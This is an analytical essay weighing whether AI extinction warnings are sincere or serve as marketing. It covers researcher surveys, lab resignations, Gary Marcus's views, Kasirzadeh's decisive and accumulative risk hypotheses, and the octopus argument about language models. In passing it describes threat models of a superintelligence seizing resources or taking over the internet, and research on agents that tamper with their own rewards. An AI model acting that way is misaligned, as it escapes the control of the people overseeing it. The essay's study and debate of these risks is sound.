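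Alexander adds that neither Hinton nor Bengio was affiliated with a major AI company. This overstates Hinton's independence, since he had worked at Google for a decade and had money in Cohere. Bengio, who had signed the pause letter, is the better example.

Other people have left AI companies and kept warning. Paul Christiano left OpenAI in 2021 to found an alignment non-profit, and later estimated a 50% chance of doom soon after AI reaches human level. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* that in September 2026 Christiano saw a "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term". Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a promise not to disparage it, though refusing could have cost him $2 million in shares. He now thinks there is about an 80% chance that AI kills everyone.

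These people kept issuing warnings after they had stopped gaining from the company's success, which one wouldn't expect if the warnings were a marketing plan. But Alexander chose them because they speak out, so even a long list of prominent people who left doesn't show how common their opinion is. He relies on a survey for that.

### The survey of AI researchers

Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI, has led several rounds of the survey. According to Alexander, 1,580 people who had presented papers at large AI conferences responded to the 2024 round. Most were academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or something comparably bad, and 72% wanted safety research to have a higher priority.

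Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that in the 2023 round, the share giving at least 10% ranged from 38% to 51%, depending on the wording. Alexander's "over half" would put 2024 at or slightly above the top of that range, but readers can't conclude that researchers had become more worried without knowing which wording produced it.

One version of the question asked how likely AI was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment," so a respondent could give a high number while expecting people to survive but permanently lose control of their future. Another version asked about the next hundred years. Kauk (2026), in *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, reports that 1,321 researchers answered the first version in 2023. Their median answer was 5% and their mean 16.2%, and the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%.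 Most thought the outcome unlikely, but a very worried minority raised the mean.

AI Impacts sent the 2023 survey to 20,066 email addresses, of which 18,459 worked. It received 2,778 responses, a 15% response rate. A low rate can skew the results if worried researchers are more willing to spend 15 minutes on such a survey. In a comment on *Survey of 2,778 AI authors*, Christiano considered the case where worried researchers were three times as likely as others to answer.

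Suppose AI Impacts invites 1,000 researchers, of whom 182 would put the risk at 10% or more. If 33% of those 182 answer, but only 11% of the other 818 do, the organisers get answers from 60 worried researchers and 90 others. The response rate is 15%, and 40% of respondents are worried, although only 18% of the researchers invited are. Christiano thought a threefold difference in response rates implausibly large, but even with one, nearly a fifth of these researchers would see a serious risk.

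Some evidence suggests that the true bias is smaller. Grace explains in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on its methods that the survey invitation described the topic as the future of AI progress and did not mention risk. Only 10.3% of respondents had a particular interest in the social impact of machines smarter than humans. Among those who had thought little or very little about that impact, the median estimate was also 5%. These respondents are unlikely to have answered the survey to publicise a danger they had hardly considered.

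The comparison most useful to Alexander also comes from the 2023 round. AI Impacts looked at researchers in industry and in universities separately and found a median of at least 5% in both groups. This is more direct evidence than his own figures for his claim that outsiders are worried too, because an overall percentage cannot show how the two groups differ. One median could still be higher than the other, so the groups may not be equally worried.

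Critics of the survey object more to its questions and sample than to its size. Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, read the questions and declined to take part. In Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, he said that many were written from the "AI-doomer" perspective, and that some required respondents to assume that somebody will build a machine that can outperform people at every task. He also doubted that most respondents had done a careful analysis. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it, because the survey did not specify how AI would cause extinction.

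These are good reasons not to treat 5% as a measurement of the danger, and Grace calls the answers rough estimates. They are weaker objections to Alexander's argument about motive, because a professor who answers a leading question hastily is still not trying to sell anything.

Mitchell's criticism is a bigger problem for him. She pointed out that AI Impacts had left out the main AI ethics conferences, including FAccT, so its sample missed many of the scholars most likely to reject extinction warnings. The survey shows that many authors at six technical venues take the risk seriously, but it can't show what AI experts in general think.

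Critics also mistrust the survey's donors. AI Impacts has received money from Open Philanthropy and Effective Altruism Funds, both of which support work on existential risk. Grace replied in Scientific American that she had written one of the best pieces on the arguments against expecting AI to wipe out humanity. In the AI Impacts document she adds that money for this kind of work has been easy to find, so she has little reason to please anyone. To reduce bias, the organisers spent about $100,000 on paying respondents, and she thinks it would be strange to then introduce bias on purpose. Donors can still influence research without asking for a result, because they decide which surveys get funded. Donors who cared mostly about wrongful arrests would probably have paid for a different survey.

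Other studies support the view that concern extends well beyond a few executives. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports the judgments of 272 experts consulted in late 2025, who gave 18 of 24 risks more than a 10% chance of catastrophic results within five years if nothing changed. Catastrophe here could mean a million deaths or a loss of $100 billion, so these are not estimates of the chance of extinction. The experts expected some of the worst harm to come from false information and concentrated power, which also worry Bender and Gebru. A year later, Sandle (2026), in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk*, reported on a survey in which more than half of the AI researchers wanted to slow or stop the development of the most advanced systems, which makes it unlikely that they were trying to advertise them.

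### Amodei's warnings before Anthropic

Alexander's second argument is about the heads of the companies, and he discusses Dario Amodei of Anthropic at length. In October 2013 Amodei joined Yudkowsky and others in a discussion of how to deal with the risk from superintelligence, and the record fills 62 pages. OpenAI and Anthropic did not yet exist, and Amodei did not work in the technology industry. In 2017, by then at OpenAI, he said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that he worked mainly on safety. He feared an arms race in which companies would neglect safety, and hoped they could learn to cooperate.

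Amodei also hired Page Hedley, a former public-interest lawyer, to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics. Alexander quotes a New Yorker article about a presentation Hedley gave to the company's executives on how to avert a "catastrophic" arms race. Hedley suggested a coalition of laboratories that would eventually work with an international body similar to NATO. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, did not see how this would help the company beat its competitors. Hedley recalled that Brockman kept asking how they could raise more money and win.

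Hedley's presentation is better evidence than any public statement. If extinction were only a message for customers, executives would have no need to discuss it among themselves, and an adviser would be unlikely to propose helping competitors. The story also partly supports the critics. Alexander writes that Amodei led a faction concerned with safety and Brockman led one concerned with business, and that Brockman usually won. We can therefore infer little about OpenAI's actions from Amodei's sincerity.

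### Coxon's resignation and his colleagues' replies

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years at OpenAI and Anthropic working on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Chivers (2026), in *AI researchers say industry is ‘gambling with our lives’*, reported his warning that the industry had not grasped the stakes of its rush towards superintelligence. Coxon had written on X that both companies were racing towards self-improving AI and neither was acting responsibly.

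Coxon anticipated the advertising charge. He wrote that the people building AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that "This is not a marketing stunt." Zeteo's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) collected his posts and the replies to them. He also said that many executives and senior researchers use milder words with the press than in private. If he is right, they are playing down their concerns in public, while an advertiser would exaggerate them.

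Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, agreed with him. Hubinger put the chance that AI kills all humans within the next decade above 10%. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but wrote that it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. A marketing department seems unlikely to choose such a public admission from the person in charge of the problem. Anna Wang, who had moved from Google DeepMind to Anthropic, called Coxon's view common among her peers.

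Alex Turner, who left Google DeepMind in June, wrote that his day job had been thinking about how to stop AI from killing everyone. He has also said that the company does not want anyone to stoke fears of extinction. If he is right, that counts against the idea that the whole industry plans to stoke them, although Turner is a former employee describing his old employer's wishes. His former colleague Neel Nanda still spoke publicly about the risk, but a company may dislike such remarks without forbidding them. In The Jerusalem Post's *AI researchers warn companies rushing self-improving systems despite safety risk*, Nanda gives at least a 10% chance that AI could lead to human extinction, which he calls "ridiculously high".

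Tenbarge (2026), in *I don’t believe AI will kill us all*, called apocalyptic announcements a "tried-and-true way to build market hype" and to influence regulation. She noted that Coxon had reportedly worked at Anthropic for only about six weeks, or at most a few months. If so, he knew less about the company than the headlines suggested, though he had also worked at its main competitor. But a short stay hardly makes him more likely to have been part of Anthropic's marketing. It is a stronger reason to doubt Alexander's remark that Coxon probably gave up millions of dollars in shares, because he may have had to stay longer to earn much of that sum.

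Zeteo's journalists were harder on those who had stayed. Drake Thomas of Anthropic wrote on X that he would burn his equity "to the ground in a heartbeat" for a 1% better chance of survival, and that he and his colleagues were simply scared. Zeteo asked whether they would still give up their equity once Anthropic's planned share sale had brought in billions. The question is fair, because an offer to give up money involves no sacrifice until somebody accepts it. Destroying his shares would not by itself make AI safer, but Thomas could resign, as Coxon did, or give the money to people working on the problem, and either would be better evidence that he means it than his post.

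An employee's wealth can also bias his judgement without making him lie. Someone with $5 million in Anthropic shares has a reason to believe that the danger is serious enough to need a careful company and manageable enough for that company to continue. But the shares give him no obvious reason to tell the public, as Hubinger did, that Anthropic has no plan.

### Sincere warnings and the race to build AI

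The resignations, the survey and the 2013 discussion are evidence about what people believe, and they make it very unlikely that most of these people are warning as part of a deliberate marketing plan. But this evidence doesn't count against Serazio's version of the argument, which doesn't depend on anyone's intentions. Alexander mentions the idea that software that sounds dangerous also sounds useful, but only as something conspirators might exploit.

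Critics who think the warnings are a claim to control AI can also accept that the warnings are sincere, and they look at what the companies do next. A few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei published an essay asking the industry to slow down. He wrote that AI models might be able to take over the entire internet within six to twelve months. He wanted companies to give outside evaluators the same access employees have, and to agree on safety standards and limits to the rate of progress. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called these proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was restraining its own development.

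Alexander answered this for the safety side in *Against SURA* (Alexander, 2026), published two weeks after his essay on corporate plots. He criticises the policy "Stop Unilaterally, Raise Awareness", under which a company that fears AI must stop building it even if its competitors carry on, and its worried employees must quit. He would prefer a decades-long worldwide pause. If governments cannot achieve one, he wants the companies that care about alignment to be as far ahead as possible. They would then stop advancing, use their lead to do alignment research with the help of very capable AI, and release a superintelligence just before a less careful competitor did.

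For example, a careful company with a six-month lead would have six months for this research. If it had stopped on its own years earlier, it would have no lead, and a less careful company would build the first superintelligence. On this reasoning, a person can believe that AI may kill everyone and still work at Anthropic. It also explains why Amodei asks for limits that would apply to several companies.

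Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, replied in *Contra Scott on SURA* (2026). He admires Alexander and accepts that the plan is carefully considered and well meant, but he finds it functionally almost identical to an American technology entrepreneur's openly domineering plan. In both, the argument is that powerful AI is dangerous, that "we are the good guys", and that the good guys should therefore build it faster than the bad ones.

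Buterin exaggerates a little. Under Alexander's plan, the leading company would stop when it got close to superintelligence, while a company that only wanted to win would keep going. Until then, the two would behave the same way, raising as much money as they could, hiring the best researchers and training the strongest models. An investor or a minister could not tell which kind she was dealing with, and the company itself might change its mind once it was ahead.

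Gebru said she hears in the warnings a coded message that AI will bring utopia if the right people control it. In *Against SURA*, Alexander openly argues for having the right people control AI, though he offers this plan as a fallback and promises no utopia. His evidence that the fear is sincere doesn't count against her reading, since sincere fear motivates the plan.

### Whether warnings bring in money

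Alexander's remaining argument is that such plots would be very stupid. It is the only one of his three that addresses the warnings' effect. Even Serazio's version fails if the warnings drive away more money than they attract.

The critics' best evidence comes from the companies' history. In February 2023 Sam Altman said that Yudkowsky, who had warned about superintelligence for years, had sped up work on AGI. Gebru and Torres likewise found that DeepMind's founders won Peter Thiel's backing after a summit organised by Yudkowsky's institute. A few founders and investors seem to have put money into AI partly because people who feared superintelligence had convinced them that it was possible.

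Yudkowsky and the people around him also described what a superintelligence with the right aims could do for humanity, and a founder may have responded to that promise and ignored the warning. A wealthy investor at a small conference in 2010 is also very different from an insurer deciding in 2023 whether to buy GPT-4. Altman's remark is therefore evidence that talk of superintelligence helped start the industry, but much weaker evidence that extinction warnings sell its products now.

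Some people sympathetic to AI safety accept some of the blame. A commenter on Akash's *Scott Alexander reacts to OpenAI's latest post* wrote that the safety community "has created the AGI race" and wondered whether this had been a good idea. But the same commenter credited ChatGPT with attracting billions of dollars from people who would never have looked into AI without a working product to try.

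Customers' reactions are harder to interpret. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes a YouGov poll of 1,770 American adults, conducted for Yahoo News in October 2025. Of those polled, 53% thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity, and 63% thought the same of people losing control of it. Yet 85% of those who had used a chatbot found it at least somewhat helpful.

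The poll's 85% includes only people who had tried a chatbot, and many of the most frightened people may never have tried one. The poll therefore does not show that fear makes people buy AI, or even that it fails to deter them. A pollster could compare chatbot use among people who expect AI to destroy humanity with use among those who don't. Even if the frightened group used chatbots more, that might be because using them had caused the fear.

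Kauk put the survey's extinction question to 241 language models in November 2026, and their average answer was 10.2%. The middle 90% of answers fell between 3.5% and 15.8%, a much narrower range than the researchers had given. Chinese models gave somewhat higher figures than American ones, the opposite of what one would expect if American companies were training their models to spread a sales message about extinction. Kauk thinks the models mostly echo what people have written, including published surveys, so their agreement is no evidence about the danger and hardly any about the companies' intentions.

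There are also signs that warnings can hurt the companies that make them. The public dislikes AI, as even Serazio grants, and politicians can respond to that. In October 2026 the US Federal Trade Commission confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI over possible violations of consumer protection law. Anthropic said the investigation could bring significant costs and changes to the design of its models. A company that frightens officials to gain their favour risks an investigation instead. However, the commission had opened its investigation in the summer and was concerned with how companies treat consumers, so it is unclear how much the extinction warnings had to do with it.

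In November the Center for AI Safety, which had organised the 2023 extinction statement, organised another that called Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Anthropic was preparing to sell its shares to the public. The signatories complained that it warned against self-improving AI while racing to build it first. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week. Some of the people best known for warning about extinction were attacking the company whose leaders warn about it most, when the attack could cost it money. This is strong evidence that they are not promoting the company. It is weaker evidence about profit, because a statement can embarrass a company without lowering its share price.

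None of these facts shows how much the warnings themselves affected sales or investment. The investment that followed the pause letter doesn't show this either, because the models were improving at the same time. Coxon's resignation would allow a better test because it happened on a known day. An economist could compare how share prices changed, from just before it to just after, at companies that depend heavily on AI and at other companies. If the first group rose by 3% and the second by 1%, the two-point difference would be a rough estimate of the effect, provided no other AI news came out around then.

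The main difficulty is that OpenAI and Anthropic had not yet sold shares to the public. The economist would have to use companies such as Microsoft, whose share price also depends on office software and much else. She would also need to study customers separately, because they may react differently from investors.

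## Positions between the two camps

Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to become powerful but think people can keep it under control, which puts them in neither camp. Gary Marcus shares the ethics critics' low opinion of language models, yet he signed the pause letter. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh accepts that AI could bring down civilisation, but thinks it might do so through the kinds of harm that ethics critics already study.

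### Gary Marcus

In 2012, Marcus wrote in the *New Yorker* that deep learning was a better ladder, but that a better ladder would not necessarily get anyone to the moon. He repeated the line in a 2023 presentation, where the moon stood for AGI, and said that AI still struggled with abstraction and reasoning. He held the same view when he signed the pause letter. In *The Open Letter Controversy*, he wrote that language models were unreliable and not close to AGI, but could still "rip apart our social fabric" because companies were releasing them so quickly and irresponsibly.

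These views are consistent because Marcus does not think a program has to be intelligent to be dangerous. GBH (2023) reported that he worried less about machines that improve themselves beyond human control than about "mediocre AI" in wide use, including by criminals and terrorists. He described a possible disaster of this kind in an interview that June, quoted in Briefly's *Human extinction threat 'overblown' says AI sage Marcus*. Somebody uses AI to manipulate the markets, Americans wrongly blame Russia, and the conflict escalates into nuclear war. "Extinction? I don't know," he added.

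Marcus did not sign the extinction statement. According to CGTN's *ChatGPT's human extinction threat 'overblown'* (2023), he asked the signatories who were trying to build AGI, "why are you working on this at all?"

The pause was a poor remedy for what worried Marcus most, because it would have left the mediocre models on sale. When he announced that he had signed the letter, he said he had not helped draft it and wondered, as Mitchell did, how anyone would tell what counted as more powerful than GPT-4. He supported the letter's spirit, which he took to be caution. He explained in Communications of the ACM that he wanted people to slow down and research how to make AI trustworthy. This is his best reason for signing, because such research could also improve the systems already in use.

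Marcus responded to Coxon's resignation twice in two days. In *Two dire warnings, one from Terence Tao*, Marcus (2026) found Coxon's account of the thinking at OpenAI and Anthropic disconcerting and plausible, but thought Coxon exaggerated what AI would do soon and said too little about current harm. He was more impressed by the warning from Tao, a mathematician. According to Josh Marshall's summary in Talking Points Memo's *More Questions About AI Dangers, With Questions From Gary Marcus*, Tao warned that AI is shutting down collaboration and information sharing in mathematics.

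The next day, Marcus (2026) began *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans* by defending Coxon. People had lied about how long Coxon had worked at Anthropic and had called him a Democratic operative without real evidence. Somebody had described him as an entry-level employee, although he had spent more than two years on a technical team at OpenAI. Marcus thought Coxon's three years at the two companies qualified him to report what people there believe, but that neither he nor his colleagues were qualified to judge how a species might die out. Marcus could therefore accept that the warning was sincere and still reject its prediction.

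Marcus does not believe that machines are superintelligent yet, though he expects they will be eventually, or that they are trying to take over the world or will any time soon. His main objection is that even a superintelligence that wanted power would need some way to kill every human being, and he has never seen anyone who predicts this give a sophisticated explanation of how it would happen. He complains that such people imagine a war between humans and machines without knowing how wars work. He found the explanation in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a bestseller by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, weak, but praised the book as a call to take the risks of AI seriously. Marcus summed up his advice as "Don't panic. Don't dismiss." in *If Anyone Builds It, Does Everybody Die?*

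Safety researchers commonly reply that a person who plays chess against a champion can expect to lose without being able to name the winning move. This is a good argument that people would lose control, but a weaker one for extinction, because killing eight billion people is a much more specific outcome than beating them. Marcus's objection is also limited, because his doubts about how machines would kill everybody do not make a permanent loss of control less likely. His view that superintelligence is not near also looks less secure since OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about how fluids flow, in the week Coxon resigned.

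Marcus sides with the critics on money. He writes that a decade of doomer talk has made the leading AI companies richer and more powerful, and that venture capitalists "toss in billions more" whenever someone says AI will kill us all. So he agrees with Serazio about the warnings' effect, though he shares Alexander's view of the motive. Like Serazio, he does not separate the effect of the warnings from that of better models. He also lists the pause letter among the doomers' publicity successes. He had signed it himself, so by his own argument he would have helped the companies a little, but he doesn't mention his signature there.

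Marshall agreed with Marcus that most insiders who predict extinction know little about the fields in which they imagine it starting, and he compared their numerical estimates to late-night dormitory talk. But he also criticised left-leaning sceptics who dismissed the whole subject as another industry scare. He thought people who appeared to be speaking in good faith could teach these sceptics that developers were rapidly building systems that often do things their makers did not intend.

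Marcus rejects warnings of extinction, but in October 2026 he told Fox Business that AI would cause deaths. Moriarty (2026) reports in *AI expert Gary Marcus warns 'reckless' technology could lead to deaths* that Marcus considered companies' self-regulation and the White House's safety frameworks insufficient.

### Decisive and accumulative risk

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (Kasirzadeh, 2024) argues that it is a mistake to treat present harms and existential risk as separate subjects. It quotes Hinton, who assumed they were separate when he told CNN that Gebru's concerns were not as "existentially serious" as his own.

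The usual view, which she calls the decisive hypothesis, is that an abrupt, large-scale event, such as a superintelligence seizing the world's resources, wipes out humanity or permanently ruins its prospects. Her accumulative hypothesis is that a series of smaller disruptions gradually weakens society until a triggering event causes an irreversible collapse.

In the decisive case, one AI system spreads its influence through everything connected to it and grows stronger as it acquires resources. In the accumulative case, many AI systems each damage some part of the economy, politics or the armed forces, and the damage in one part makes the others more fragile. Some of these effects reinforce themselves. For example, a government that increases surveillance of its citizens may provoke resistance and then respond with more surveillance.

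Kasirzadeh illustrates this with a 2040 scenario she calls "the perfect storm MISTER". MISTER stands for manipulation, insecurity, surveillance and the erosion of trust, economic destabilisation, and rights infringement. In the scenario, automation has eliminated nearly 40% of the jobs that existed before 2025, and the richest 0.1% of people control over 70% of the world's wealth. Deepfakes have made rational public debate almost impossible. Criminals break into household devices such as refrigerators and use networks of them to attack power grids.

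In the scenario, nobody has built a superintelligence, but an AI-driven cyberattack then hits power grids on three continents at once. The blackouts bring down financial markets that AI has already destabilised, and riots follow. Years of false information have left people too distrustful to cooperate in restoring order. Governments are too busy with their own crises to organise a joint response, and regional conflicts grow into larger wars.

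The argument depends on the harms making one another worse. Suppose a society with healthy institutions has a 1% chance of never recovering from a blackout on this scale (the numbers are invented). If each of four weaknesses adds one percentage point, the chance rises to 5%, but if each doubles the chance, it rises to 16%. Kasirzadeh thinks the harms amplify one another, as in the second calculation, but she doesn't estimate how much. She proposes computer simulations to find out.

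She considers the objection that civilisations have collapsed before and humanity has survived and recovered. She replies that the modern world is far more interconnected, and that COVID-19 showed how quickly a crisis in one region can disrupt economies and supply chains everywhere. The pandemic is good evidence that damage spreads, but economies and supply chains largely recovered, so it does little to show that the damage would be permanent.

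Her hypothesis is less open to the charge of hype because it doesn't assume that AI systems have minds or aims of their own, and it applies even to software that often fails. Idaho's faulty formula for disability benefits could undermine trust in government as much as a clever deepfake could. The hypothesis would also give the insurer who was considering GPT-4 little reason to buy it.

The 2040 scenario is easier to accuse of hype. Its AI systems handle their own maintenance and creative development, replace a large share of the workforce and sway the public with personalised propaganda. A company could use the first two claims to attract investors. Doctorow's complaint about critics who accept Meta's boasts of controlling what people buy could apply to the third. Futurism reports that Marcus has made a similar complaint about jobs, attributing much of the fear of mass unemployment to industry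 propaganda. But Kasirzadeh's claims are about 2040, not the products of 2024, and they may come true. She could have told the story with weaker AI, but the collapse of civilisation would then have been harder to believe.

The philosopher Toby Ord, whose work on existential risk Kasirzadeh cites, defines existential catastrophe in a way that excludes her hypothesis. He writes that it must be "the decisive moment of human history" and not a combination of events that is bad in total. This definition doesn't show that such a combination is impossible, though. A better objection is that somebody who expects superintelligence within a few years has little reason to study a collapse that takes until 2040, except that weakened institutions would also be worse at controlling a superintelligence.

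Critics of the extinction warnings can object that Kasirzadeh keeps the idea that AI could destroy humanity, though by way of deepfakes and unemployment. They want to discard that idea, which Ball says the AI industry imposed on the public. The hypothesis may also suggest that a wrongful arrest matters mainly as a step towards collapse, whereas Whittaker had told Hinton, in effect, that it is already serious enough for the person arrested.

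Kasirzadeh's practical proposal should appeal to both camps. She wants international monitoring of the most advanced AI, comparable to the controls on nuclear weapons, to guard against a decisive catastrophe. She also wants a network of regulators to guard against an accumulative one. Each would watch one sector and share what it learns, as financial regulators do when they look for risks to the whole banking system. The network would be useful even if civilisation were in no danger, because the regulators would still find fraud, discrimination and insecure software.

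Other writers have also connected the two sets of concerns. The computer security researcher Nicholas Carlini places extinction on the same spectrum as AI's other risks, at the end where models become smarter than the ones he has in mind. He asks people who fear doom to talk about the risks the public is willing to hear about, and everyone else to see doom as one step beyond their own worries. Garrison Lovely, in Jacobin's *Is There a Way Out of AI Doomerism?* (2026), accepts that AI poses existential risks but thinks managing them means challenging the industry's concentrated power. Gebru and her co-authors had named that concentration as a harm in 2023.

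### Lazar and Nelson's sociotechnical approach

Later in 2023, Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson published "AI safety on whose terms?" in Science. Lazar had replied to the extinction statement with Howard and Narayanan, and Nelson was a former acting director of the White House's science office. Lazar's *Advocating for Sociotechnical AI Safety with Alondra Nelson in Science* says they argued against a narrowly technical approach to safety and wanted more "sociotechnical" research, which studies an AI system together with the people and institutions around it. Data & Society's *Why AI Safety Requires a Sociotechnical Approach* put their article first on a reading list and noted that safety engineers have long worked this way.

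A technical researcher would try to make Whisper invent fewer sentences. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask why the hospital deletes its recordings and whether the nurses have time to check the notes. Sociotechnical researchers could study a far more dangerous system in the same way, by asking whether competition is pushing its developer to release it before the tests are finished.

Lazar then helped bring the two groups of researchers together. Stanford HAI's *Workshop on Sociotechnical AI Safety* (2024) describes a November 2023 meeting between people working on AI safety and people working on fairness, accountability, transparency and ethics. Lazar concluded, according to Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society, that setting goals such as safety requires deep technical work and an equally good understanding of incentives and power. Rishi Bommasani of Stanford suggested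 that the public needs to know more about how companies develop AI before it can tell where to intervene. Bender and Gebru had demanded disclosure for much the same reason.

### "AI Safety for Everyone"

Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh (2025), in *AI Safety for Everyone*, tested the idea that AI safety is mainly about existential risk by reviewing published safety research. They searched Web of Science and Scopus, two databases of mostly peer-reviewed work, up to 1 November 2023. Each paper's title, abstract or keywords had to include a term for AI, a form of "safe", "robust" or "align", and a word for a stage in a system's life, such as design or deployment. They had 2,666 papers after removing duplicates, and found another 117 by starting from 11 influential works and following citations.

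They then discarded papers that were not primarily about AI, were not clearly motivated by a need for safe AI, or applied only to a very specific use. They kept 383, about one in seven, and sorted them by the risks each paper addressed.

The largest group of papers dealt with noise and outliers, which are faulty or unusual data that cause a system to make mistakes. The next largest dealt with a lack of monitoring, which includes privacy violations and systems whose workings nobody can inspect. The smallest of the eight groups, undesirable behaviour, contained the few papers that discussed existential risk directly, along with mathematical work on agents that rewrite their own code or tamper with their own rewards.

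Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh conclude that AI safety continues the older work of making aircraft, medicines and power stations safe. Some of its methods, such as those for resisting deliberate attacks, are useful both for today's spam filters and for much more powerful future systems. They do not want research on existential risk to stop, but they warn that presenting the field as a campaign against extinction may exclude researchers who do not share that fear and turn people who doubt the danger against safety measures in general.

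The review's sources and search terms limit what it can show. Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh acknowledge that they left out most preprints (papers released before peer review), much of the research from AI companies, and online forums such as LessWrong. People who worry about extinction publish heavily in those places, so the review cannot show that they are a small part of the field. The search term "robust" also brought in a lot of engineering research on noisy data, and they did not search for "bias", "fairness" or "labour". The overlap they found is therefore mostly between AI safety and traditional engineering. It is weaker evidence of overlap with research on the worker exploitation and discrimination that concern Gebru and Bender.

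*What Is AI Safety?* (2025) argues that work on bias, misinformation and privacy is part of AI safety, and that people should judge every effort to prevent harm from AI on its merits.

Safety researchers can object that such a broad definition makes it easy to neglect the hardest problem. A government could fund a hundred studies of biased hiring software and report great progress on safety while nobody knew how to align a superintelligence. Separate budgets would help, but only if officials remembered that one kind of work can't substitute for the other.

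Some ethics critics do not want their work to be called safety. Bender had already rejected the idea of a "schism" between two halves of one field. Brian Chen, the policy director of Data & Society, raised a related concern about a November 2023 speech in which Vice-President Kamala Harris defined AI safety to include threats to individuals and communities as well as to humanity. In *The Siren Song of "AI Safety"*, Chen (2023) noted that many people applauded her for mentioning current harms, but he was uneasy that the speech still anchored policy to "safe AI". A promise of safety may mean little to someone who thinks a system should not exist. For example, a protester may think facial recognition should not exist, however accurate it is.

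## Whether language models are only text generators

The argument that extinction warnings advertise AI begins with the claim that language models only produce text. Bender and Hanna took this to mean that the models do not understand what they write, cannot reason and are nothing like the minds people fear. A proof checker can show whether a model has solved a new problem, but there is no agreed test for whether it understands the solution.

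Language models are only text generators in the sense that their output is always a series of tokens. But other software can run those tokens as commands. If an AI agent writes a line of code that deletes a folder, and the program around it executes the line, the folder is deleted. A model connected to the right software can therefore send payments or change a website by writing text. The important disagreement is about how models produce the text and how well they do it.

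### The octopus argument

*Climbing towards NLU* (natural language understanding), by Bender and the computational linguist Alexander Koller (2020), makes the best-known case that language models do not understand language. The paper won a prize at the field's main conference. According to *To Dissect an Octopus*, an essay on the controversy, the dispute started with a blog post and a long Twitter discussion in 2018.

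Bender and Koller define form as the observable part of language, such as marks on a page or sounds. They define meaning as the relation between a form and what a speaker intends to communicate with it, which usually concerns something outside language. A listener understands an expression by recovering that intention. For example, someone who hears "it's cold in here" and closes the window has understood what the speaker meant.

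They then tell a story in which two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English and has never seen the islands, but it is very good at finding statistical patterns, and after a while it can predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

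For a while A notices nothing. If she describes a sunset, the octopus can reply as B used to. When she invents a coconut catapult and sends instructions for building one, the octopus cannot build it because it does not know what rope or a coconut is, but it can still congratulate her on a good idea. A will probably be satisfied with the answer because she assumes that B wrote it and meant it.

Then a bear attacks A, who has some sticks and urgently asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus has seen no similar exchange and cannot work out an answer from what bears and sticks are like, because it has never connected those words with anything. Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form "has a priori no way to learn meaning". More eavesdropping would not help, since it would only supply more form. Weil, in a profile of Bender for New York magazine, wrote that a language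 model, like the octopus, has no access to the things that words refer to.

The story supports two conclusions: the octopus does not know what "bear" refers to, and it will fail when A needs help with something new. The second is a prediction about behaviour. Bender and Koller tried the bear question on GPT-2, then a leading model, and got useless answers. It also struggled with sums as simple as three plus five. Today's models give sensible advice about bears, but this alone proves little, because the web is full of such advice and now also includes discussions of the octopus paper. A fair test needs a problem whose solution nobody has written down.

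### Replies to the argument

Some philosophers and cognitive scientists reject this definition of meaning. In *Meaning without reference in large language models*, Steven Piantadosi and Felix Hill (2022) argue that much of a word's meaning lies in how its concept relates to other concepts. Nobody can point at justice, for example, but someone who knows how it relates to fairness, law and punishment understands much of what the word means. A model could learn such relations from text. Bender can answer that the relations mean something to people only because some of their words are tied to experience. Piantadosi and Hill's argument is stronger for abstract subjects, including most of mathematics, than for physical objects such as coconuts.

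Another reply distinguishes what developers train a model to do from what the model computes to do it. For example, a model might have to predict what follows "4,817 plus 2,365 equals". There are 81 million ordered pairs of four-digit numbers, and most of their sums appear nowhere on the web, so a model that only stored sums it had seen would usually fail. A model that carried out the addition would predict 7,182 every time. Training reinforces whatever lowers prediction error, including a method of adding if the model can learn one. A text predictor could therefore compute more than word frequencies, though this doesn't show that any particular model does.

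Training by reward adds an objective that Bender and Koller's octopus did not have. When developers reward a model for code that passes its tests, its training depends on whether the program works, as well as on how closely its text resembles other text. Bender and Koller limited their thesis to systems trained on form alone, and accepted that a system might learn meaning from data that connects form with something else. Their argument therefore does not apply directly to the models of 2026, which developers also train on images. Bender could still object that a model given a score of 1 for a working program learns nothing about what the program is for.

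Safety researchers can also accept the octopus argument and still deny that a lack of understanding implies a lack of danger. A chess program does not know what a bishop is, in Bender and Koller's sense, but it still beats every human player. If a program finds a flaw in a hospital's network and shuts the network down, the patients are in the same danger whether or not the program understood the word "hospital". It would be hard for Bender to object, because most of the harm she warns about comes from systems that, in her view, understand nothing.

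### Planning a rhyme and adding two numbers

Researchers have begun to examine what happens inside a model before it writes. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model. They built a more readable substitute for parts of the model from "features", components that each become active for a recognisable idea, such as a particular word or a city's location. They traced how these features influenced one another on a given prompt, then changed the corresponding activity in the original model to see whether its output changed as they had predicted from the tracing.

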